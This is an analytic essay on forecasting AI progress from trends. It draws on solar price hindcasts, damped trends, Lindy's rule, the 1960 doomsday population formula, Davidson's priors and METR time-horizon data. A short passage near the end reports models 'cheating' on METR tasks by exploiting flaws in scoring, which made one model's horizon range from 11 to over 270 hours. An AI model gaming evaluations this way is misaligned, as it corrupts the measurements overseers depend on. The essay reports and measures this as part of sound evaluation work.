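Other comparisons disagree about whether experience curves or time trends are better. *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019) quotes two of them. Nagy and colleagues looked at 62 technologies and found that experience curves gave the best forecasts, though time trends did almost as well. Magee and colleagues looked at 28 fields and judged the time trend to be more fundamental. They used performance records set by many designs from different factories. AI trend lines also tend to follow record-setting models from several companies, so Magee's result may be more relevant here.

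The near-tie between forecasts based on time and those based on inputs means that a steady trend in AI progress is little evidence of what causes it. If production, spending or computing power drives progress, the trend will look as if time drives it for as long as those inputs grow steadily. The two kinds of forecast would diverge only when growth in the inputs changed, and by then a forecaster relying on time alone would already be making errors.

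### The 2013 solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond also published a solar forecast that can now be checked. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the price was falling about 10% a year, with noise of 15 percentage points, and they expected the decline to continue. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2025, their method gives a median price of $0.25 and a 95% range of $0.05 to $1.23, all in 2013 dollars.

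The price at the end of 2025 was about 9 cents, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on the solar industry's annual roadmap. Adjusted for US inflation of somewhat more than a third over the period, that is between 6 and 7 cents in 2013 dollars. The median forecast was nearly four times the actual price. The actual price was still inside the 95% range, although the forecast gave only about a one in twenty chance of a price that low. If Farmer and Lafond had assumed independent shocks, the range would have started at about 7.5 cents and the price would have fallen outside it.

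At a steady decline of 10% a year, the median forecast would reach the 2025 price in about 2038, thirteen years late. Prices fell about twice as fast after 2013 as their long-run average, and when the expected decline is this slow, a faster one moves the date by many years.

Part of the fall in panel prices may not last. *Trends 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), reports that extreme overcapacity from 2023 onwards pushed prices so low that they threatened manufacturers' survival. Prices reached lows of $0.07 to $0.09 in 2024 and early 2025, according to PV Tech's *Chinese government policies and production cuts to drive up module prices*. But even if a sustainable price were 50% above the one at the end of 2025, the median forecast would still have been too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is also rough because no single price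 series covers the whole period. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards.

Using an experience curve would still have given a poor forecast. Lafond and colleagues estimated that the price falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, the fall since 2013 would have required cumulative production to grow roughly 750-fold, but the growth rate they assumed gives only about 45-fold in twelve years. Yet the industry roadmap's long-run estimate of the fall per doubling has barely changed, from 25.8% in the previous edition to 26.0% for 1976 to 2025, as TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports. A fifty-year average can look stable even when a forecast for the next twelve years would have been far off.

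Farmer and Lafond also made a more casual extrapolation of the world's solar energy use. At a growth rate of 42.5% a year, solar would supply around a tenth of all energy by 2025 and 20% by 2027. IEA PVPS estimated that installed panels could supply at least 10% of the world's electricity in 2025. Electricity generation uses about 40% of primary energy, by Farmer and Lafond's figure, so solar's share of all energy was nearer 4%. Solar use grew more slowly than extrapolated, even though its price fell much faster than the trend. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential trend, and they gave no error range for their forecast of solar use.

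The rapid fall in solar and wind prices may be ending. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025) says they have begun to stabilise after more than a decade of steep declines. Even if solar panel prices stay flat in real terms until 2030, they will be less than half the median forecast for that year.

### Damped trends

Forecasters of business and economic data hedge differently against a fading trend, by assuming that its slope will shrink a little with each step into the future. This is called damping the trend.

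Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared damped and straight trends on 1,001 series from an earlier forecasting competition. The series covered company and industry sales, economic statistics and population data. Both methods keep a running estimate of the current level and slope. The straight version adds the full slope at every future step. The damped version multiplies the slope at each step by a factor φ, which is estimated from each series' past data. If φ is 0.9, the first step adds 90% of the slope, the second adds 81%, and so on, and the forecast levels off as the total added approaches nine times the original slope.

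| Steps ahead | Average error, damped | Average error, straight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |

Damping made little difference to forecasts one or two steps ahead but helped more at longer horizons, where straight trends tended to overshoot. The median error over all horizons fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, a smaller improvement than in the average error, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding very large misses. *Exponential smoothing*, a later review by Gardner, concludes that it is still difficult to beat a damped trend applied to every series. *Why the damped trend works*, published after that review, quotes Fildes and colleagues, who considered the method a "benchmark forecasting method for all others to beat".

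These results don't necessarily mean that every AI trend line should bend downwards. The case for damping depends on how erratic the trend has been, and a steady yearly trend gives little reason for it. Gardner and McKenzie looked at yearly series separately in a subset of 111 series, and most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The method damped only about 20% of those, and was about as accurate as the straight trend. In the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic, it damped over 70% and forecast better than the straight trend. A rival system that damped every series made some extremely large errors, and its forecasts fell well below the data when the trend was strong.

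A straight line in the competition forecasts added a fixed amount at each step, whereas a straight AI trend line on a logarithmic scale represents increases that keep growing. Gardner and McKenzie allowed for growing steps in their equations but called them "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting. Their tests therefore provide no direct evidence about damping the logarithm of a fast-growing quantity.

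Damping can greatly delay a crossing date. The worked example needs 7 doublings at an initial 3 a year, which takes 2.3 years without damping, 2.9 years with φ at 0.9, and 3.9 years with φ at 0.8. With φ at 0.6, the measure levels off after 4.5 doublings and never reaches the threshold. Forecasters could not reliably distinguish between these values of φ using only a few years of AI data.

### From a cost to a new kind of system

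The record of other technologies partly supports premise 2 of the argument, that a measured rate of progress will continue. At least for technologies that kept improving, a simple trend can be used to forecast costs with errors of a roughly predictable size. These errors are large, and larger than a model with independent shocks predicts.

All of these tests forecast a quantity that people already knew how to measure. Anyone can look up the price of a solar panel in 2025 and compare it with the forecast. Even then, prices are hard to compare over time because products change. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved dramatically over the years, so a falling price per set understates the progress.

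They came closest to forecasting an arrival when they calculated the date at which solar panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor. They assumed that the competitor cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and would not get cheaper on average. With the cost of solar falling by 10% a year, the two costs would cross in about 2024. A forecast of when a trend will reach the threshold for general AI has the same form, but the threshold for solar was a price, so it was clear what reaching it would mean.

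A better parallel for general AI would be using the falling cost of transistors in 1970 to predict when a machine could hold a conversation. A forecaster could have used the trend to estimate when a given number of transistors would cost a thousand dollars, but not how many such a machine would need, or whether a lack of transistors was the obstacle.

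## How long can a steady trend be expected to last?

Hindcasts of technologies that kept improving can't show how long improvement tends to last. The best way to judge that is to understand what drives the trend. An epidemiologist, for example, can use how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it to estimate when cases will level off. A forecaster who knows only that a trend has been steady for T years can still use a simple rule to estimate the probability that it will last a given time longer.

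### Lindy's rule and Gott's argument

According to Lindy's rule, the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. The name comes from Lindy's, a delicatessen in New York where comedians had theories about how long shows would run. As a formula, the rule is

P(lasts t more years) = T ÷ (T + t)

When t equals T, the trend has a one-half chance of lasting as long again as it already has.

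The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave an argument for the formula in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Astronomers assume that the Earth is not in a special place in the universe, and Gott assumed that an observer likewise does not see a thing at a special time in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more if that share is no more than T/(T + t), and the probability of this is also T/(T + t).

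Gott first tried the argument on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited in 1969. He gave it a 50% chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by Carlton Caves, a physicist and critic of the rule, retells the story.

Raising the confidence level to 95% widens the range to between 1/39 of the trend's present age and 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is from about nine weeks to 273 years.

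### Seven years of AI progress

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's rule to AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He was replying to people who answer steep AI charts by saying that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. He agrees, but points out that this doesn't show when the leveling off will happen. He argues that people should use a model of what drives AI progress if they have one, and start from Lindy's rule if they treat AI as a black box. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

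Alexander also describes the rule as meaning that a process will continue, "on average", about as long as it already has. That is true of the median but not of the mean, which is infinite because the formula makes very long lifetimes so common. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, works out what follows if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, which requires long lifetimes to be rarer. If the mean remaining life equals the age, T, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of T/(T + t). Nothing about AI favours either version of the rule, but the chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years is 22% under the first and 40% under the second.

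The worked example needed another 2.3 years of steady progress to reach its threshold. The chance of getting them depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Start of the trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of another 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, when AI research began | 70 years | 97% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 75% |
| 2024, when the pace picked up | 2 to 3 years | 47% to 57% |
| October 2025, when progress at Anthropic accelerated | about 1 year | 30% |

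All four dates are defensible for some purpose, because AI has been improving for longer than it has been improving at this particular rate. A forecast of a crossing date depends on the rate, so it should use the age of the trend at that rate. The 2.3 years came from a doubling time of four months, which is the faster recent pace. That pace has held for two to three years, so its chance of lasting until the crossing is about a half. A forecaster who prefers the seven-year record should also use its slower doubling time of seven months. The crossing then takes 4.1 years, and a seven-year trend has a 63% chance of lasting that long. The 75% figure combines the seven-year age with the four-month doubling time.

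These probabilities are also a reason to trust the earlier error ranges less, because those ranges assumed a constant slope. In the four-month case, the 80% range for the crossing date ended 3.5 years from now. A trend that is two to three years old has only a 36% to 46% chance of still holding then.

However, a trend can also end by speeding up. Lindy's rule estimates how long the slope will stay the same but does not predict which way it will change, so a 50% chance that the current pace ends before the crossing date is not a 50% chance of delay.

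### When is age a good guide?

In *Predicting future duration from present age: Revisiting a critical assessment of Gott's rule* (2008), Caves accepted only part of Gott's argument. If someone picks a thing at random from everything now in progress, without knowing its age, there is a 50% chance that it is in the first half of its life. But Gott applied the rule to things whose age he knew, which changes the problem.

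Before learning the age, a forecaster has some view of how long such things last. Learning that a trend has reached age T rules out all the shorter lifetimes and leaves the relative odds of the longer ones as they were. So

P(lasts t more years) = share of lifetimes longer than T + t ÷ share longer than T

This equals T/(T + t) only if doubling any age halves the number of things that reach it, which means that they have no typical lifetime. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is the best one available when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and a bad one otherwise.

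Caves tested this with dogs in 1999. He listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared, and its 95% range was right for 94.55% of them. This is less impressive than it looks, because the list included leaders at every stage of their time in office. According to Caves' analysis, the rule has to work for a whole group like that. It can still be badly wrong for a leader who took office yesterday or one who has ruled for forty years.

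People also don't come across trends at random moments. They start drawing a line once there are enough points, and they argue about it most when progress is unusually fast or seems about to change. If a striking new model prompts someone to ask how long the AI trend will last, that timing biases the answer, but nobody knows in which direction.

Real lifetimes don't follow a single pattern. *A Universal Lifetime Distribution for Multi-Species Systems* (2015) reports that the lifetimes of Japanese firms that went bankrupt in 1997 were close to exponential, meaning that an old firm was about as likely to fail in the next year as a young one. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) reports the same for extinctions among artiodactyls, the group of mammals that includes deer and cattle. For products such as noodles, juice and sandwiches, the risk of disappearing fell with age,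 though more slowly than Lindy's rule implies. To find out which pattern technology trends follow, someone would need a list of trends compiled without regard to how they ended, and Farmer and Lafond's sample was not compiled that way.

AI has some identifiable time scales. For example, 80,000 Hours expects limits on computing power and research staff around 2030. Anyone who finds such estimates credible has a reason not to use Lindy's rule.

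### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

An unusually long trend failed not long after three researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, cooperate better as their numbers grow, so that the growth rate rises with the population. This is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The curve that best fitted the data was

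population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

The population on this curve roughly doubles each time the time left halves, and becomes infinite when no time is left. The fit put that moment at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the paper named Friday 13 November 2026. The data typically deviated from the curve by only 7%. The paper also found that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

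The date was partly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the forecast was explicitly conditional on growth continuing as before. When the date came in 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive. For a long time, though, the population was larger than the formula predicted. The years in the table, when the world reached four, five and eight billion people, come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

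| Year | Population from the 1960 formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 2022 | 37 billion | 8 billion |

In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the curve only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

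The growth rate had peaked thirty years earlier, at 2.3% a year in 1963, and is now 0.9%, according to Our World in Data. Under the formula, the rate would have kept rising and passed 2.3% by 1984, so actual growth must have fallen below the formula's rate by then at the latest. But growth in the 1960s had been well above the formula's rate, which put the population ahead of the forecast, and it stayed ahead until the 1990s. Throughout that time, anyone who checked only the size of the population would have seen the forecast confirmed.

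The peak was also hard to recognise when it happened. In the World Bank data on FRED's *Population Growth for World*, growth was 2.12% in 1963 and still 2.08% in 1970. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The timing of his forecast may not have been pure bad luck, because population growth attracted the most attention when it was fastest, and a forecaster who takes up a subject then is more likely than usual to be near a peak.

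Lindy's rule would have done badly here, because it gives a 1,960-year-old trend less than a 2% chance of ending within 33 years. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko later refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that the pattern von Foerster described began only around 1700. With that starting date, the rule gives an 11% chance of a break within 33 years, which makes the outcome much less surprising. Nobody in 1960 had distinguished the age of the trend from the age of the data. Similarly, nobody can be sure today whether the AI trend began in 2019 or 2024.

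Knowing why the population was growing would have helped more than a better estimate of how long it had been growing. It had grown quickly mainly because fewer children were dying, as the demographer Dean Spears explained to Popular Science. Death rates can fall only so far, and families tend to have fewer children once most children survive. Demographers already understood this in 1960, and some wrote to *Science* to call the forecast ridiculous.

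### Forecasts of a bend that came too soon

The demographers' own forecasts were too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) discusses an essay on the doomsday forecast by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. The doomsday formula was more accurate for two decades, even though it eventually predicted an infinite population. The demographers knew why the formula had to fail and were right that growth would slow, but they expected the slowdown too early.

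Alexander gives other examples of the same mistake. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates in several countries would soon level off, but they kept falling at the same pace. He also cites a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares solar installations with successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each edition projected that yearly installations would stop growing or shrink slightly, but they kept rising. His leading example is an S-curve that a team at the Wharton business school fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026. Shortly afterward, a new model's time horizon was far from the curve.

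Lindy's rule helps explain why forecasts that a trend is about to end fail repeatedly. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted seven years has a one in eight chance of ending in the next year. Someone who predicts every year that the trend is about to end will therefore be wrong most of the time, even if it is certain to end eventually.

Alexander chose his examples because forecasts that the trend would bend had been wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts are wrong. He also mentions the airspeed record, which stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h after several generations of engine, and he allows that South Korea's birth rate may finally have flattened. For solar power, the official outlooks were too low, but Farmer and Lafond's straight extrapolation of its use was too high.

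### Do fast-growing economies stay fast?

Economists have measured persistence by comparing countries' growth rates in one decade with those in the next. Easterly, Kremer, Pritchett and Summers (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between decades. Country characteristics, such as levels of education, were far more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. If the correlation is 0.2 and growth rates are equally spread out in both decades, a country that grew 4 percentage points faster than average in one decade would be expected to grow only 0.8 points faster than average in the next. Pritchett and Summers (2014) applied this finding to China and India in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*. They argued that exceptionally rapid growth rarely persists, and that in developing countries it often ends in a sudden drop.

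It is unclear what average AI progress would fall back to, because AI has no group of peers like the hundred or more others a country can be compared with. Other technologies are the nearest substitute, and their rates of improvement seem to have been fairly persistent, since Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they averaged over longer periods. The finding about countries is a better reason to doubt that the fastest part of the AI record will continue than to doubt the longer trend. Forecasters single out the period since 2024 because it was fast, and a period chosen for that reason is likely to include some good luck that won't recur.

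### A forecast without a capability trend

Researchers have worked on AI for 70 years without producing general AI. Lindy's rule gives that record a 97% chance of lasting at least another 2.3 years. The same rule gave the seven-year trend a 75% chance of lasting long enough to reach the threshold in the worked example. Both figures can be right only if reaching that threshold would probably not amount to general AI. If it would, a forecaster has to decide which record is better evidence, and the rule provides no way to choose.

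*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the approach based on the years of failure. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering more specific evidence. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly updates on the resources going into AI research, plus the news that general AI did not yet exist. He asked how likely this person should think it was that general AI would arrive by the end of 2036.

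He started with Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance of at least one success in the next 16 years. Lindy's formula also gives 20%, because it puts the chance of continued failure at 64 ÷ (64 + 16), or 80%.

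Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance that researchers would succeed in their very first year. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-trial probability, 1/X. With the setting he preferred for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance of success within t more years, after n years of failure, is approximately

t ÷ (X + n + t)

This is Lindy's formula with X years of failure added to the record. To choose X, he considered how often comparable efforts succeed, such as a serious scientific field's attempts to build ambitious but feasible technologies. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. An X of 300 gives a 4% chance (16 ÷ 380) of general AI by 2036. An X of 100 gives 9%, and 1,000 gives 1%.

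He then tried other definitions of a trial. If a trial is a given percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems, then a few years of rapid growth contain many trials. The central estimates rise to 8% for research work and 15% for computing power. These definitions include a trend in effort, but not in what AI can do. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that general AI will never exist. The result was about 8%, and other inputs he considered plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

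Davidson offered the 8% estimate in March 2021 as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence. He acknowledged that the first-trial probability matters more than any other input and rests on highly subjective judgments. His calculation suggests that the failures up to 2020 were weak evidence against general AI by 2036. Someone would arrive at a probability below about 5% only if they had believed from the start that the project would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

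At the end of 2026, with X at 300, 70 years of failure and ten years left, the calendar-year calculation gives 10 ÷ 380, or less than 3%. That is lower than the 4% of 2021 because the formula's only new input is six more years without general AI.

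## How steady has AI progress been?

Davidson's estimate excludes, by design, what AI systems can do. METR's time horizons measure that, at least for software and research tasks, starting with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Horizons have grown enormously since then, but their doubling time depends on which years a forecaster includes.

### Time horizons since 2019

The table shows selected leading models. The first six horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. METR published the figure for Opus 4.6 after correcting its method in March.

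| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
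| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in less than three years. METR calculated these doubling times in January 2026, before it tested Opus 4.6:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Larger set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for 2019 onwards includes the fast growth since 2024, so horizons must have taken more than 196 days to double before 2024.

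Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months. A data page by Dror Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models, gives 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November 2026 update. According to that report, horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling every four months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

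Four months is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January, but the tasks, the period and the method of calculation have all changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean progress has slowed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI also shows that progress sped up in 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before then. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

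Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon (at an 80% success rate). Eight points a year then means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 to 15 points a year means one about every four months. Both are close to METR's own figures. The two measures are bound to agree on average, because the rule comes from the models on METR's chart. But the same rule works before and after 2024, which suggests that both measures changed pace at about the same time.

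### Measurement error

When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR finds the interval by repeating the calculation many times with tasks and attempts drawn at random from its results. Draws with harder tasks give shorter horizons. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Writing for METR, one of the original paper's main authors admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

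Every model attempts much the same tasks, so an unrepresentative choice of tasks tends to move all the horizons in the same direction. This makes comparisons between models a little more precise than the individual figures. Even so, the same author sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Errors of this size have little effect on the trend over the whole record. The author notes that GPT-2's horizon could be half a second or three seconds without changing the slope much. A rough calculation from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 163 days with the half-second horizon and 196 days with the three-second one, so a sixfold error changes the doubling time by about a fifth.

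The same kind of error matters much more over a short period. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes in nine months, a doubling time of 113 days. The doubling time would be 182 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its newer, narrower interval, and 76 days if it was at the top.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions are the main reason the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR believes the new set measures a slightly different trend because its mix of task difficulty is slightly different.

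### Running out of long tasks

Measurement error has grown because the best models can now do most of METR's tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

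With so few long tasks, small details of the calculation can affect the estimates. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

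METR then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation. Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the tasks, was the most sensitive:

| Calculation | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12 h |
| Perfect scores assumed on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

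Oddly, giving Opus 4.6 better scores in the second row shortens its horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

The adjustment for task lengths is needed because the lengths are rough estimates and the longest estimates are likely to be too high, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to what it would be with no error. METR warns that this adjustment is very uncertain.

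About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded at four of them in at most half its attempts, while Opus 4.6 nearly always succeeded. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

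All the results in the table fall within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours. But the adjustments have much less effect on older models, so they change the slope. The doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 97 days if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, and 143 days if it is at 5 hours 20 minutes. Much of the apparent speed of the past year or so therefore depends on choices that METR is unsure about.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating, which means passing a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, made the measurements even less reliable. METR checks for cheating and has people review suspicious attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored. The highest figure is about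 25 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Kinniment and colleagues did add longer tasks in METR's November update, but they still say in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

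### Why the scatter looks small

The points on METR's chart lie surprisingly close to a straight line, considering how large the errors are. One reason is that the trend line uses only models that beat every earlier one when they came out, which were 17 of the 33 models in METR's original data. Such a chart leaves out disappointing releases instead of showing them as low points. The best of several companies' models will also usually improve more smoothly than any one company's.

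Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated its analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and reached the same broad conclusions. Choosing only record-setters therefore doesn't fully explain the acceleration, although it does make progress look smoother.

The chart's scale also makes scatter hard to see. Horizons doubled about 14 to 16 times from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, so an error of a factor of two in a model's horizon moves its point by only 6% or 7% of the chart's height.

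*How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, goes further, suggesting that METR's method produces a straight line almost automatically. It points out that most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original set. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post also finds a similar trend using only each model's total score, without considering which tasks the model passed.

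A METR employee replied that the shape of the fitted curve doesn't cause the exponential trend, since other curves give the same trend. It arises because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' total scores have risen at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter showed how much the spread of task lengths matters. OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% overall, GPT-5 about 70% and Opus 4.5 about 75%, and the gain of about nine percentage points from o3 to Opus 4.5 tripled the time horizon.

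The steady rise in scores is a real finding, because the line would have bent if models had stopped improving for months. But the number of hours each extra point adds to the time horizon depends on which tasks METR included. With a different mix of tasks, the same steady progress could have produced a line that bends.

### Did the pace really change in 2024?

METR's original paper mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later post, that suggestion rested on only six data points. Epoch AI's report of April 2026 used more data to examine four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. WeirdML showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before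 the suspected change.

Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. These models seem to have brought a one-off jump in ability followed by progress two to three times as fast, although several other curves fit the data almost as well. Around the same time, companies also began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

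OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the point where Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising faster. The jump may explain this gap, because a continuous line with one bend can't jump and has to steepen early to reach the later points.

A one-off jump would also make the recent trend look faster than it is. Fitting a line from early 2024 counts the jump as ordinary growth, but a forecaster has no reason to expect the same jump again. This may partly explain why METR's figure of 89 days was shorter than the later readings.

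Becker doubts that reinforcement learning changed the overall pace of progress. He argues that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a trend break from a noisy continuation of the old trend. He thinks luck may have played a part, along with the growing resemblance between METR's tasks and the tasks companies train on. He also suspects that METR's harder tasks favour AI, because some of them, such as those in RE-Bench, let a model check its score any number of times while it works. The later results for Opus 4.6 fit this suspicion, since the same five tasks raised its horizon so much.

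The difficulty is visible in just five of the models from the first table:

| From | To | Months between releases | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 14 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1.2 |

If all four gains belong to a single random walk with drift, the slope is about 2.6 doublings a year and the yearly noise is just under 2. The noise is then about 0.7 times the slope, within the range of 0.5 to 1 for the five fastest technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. If the trend changed in May 2024 and only the last three gains count, the slope is about 4.1 doublings a year and the noise is about 0.8. Relative to its speed, AI progress would then be far steadier than progress in transistors or DNA sequencing.

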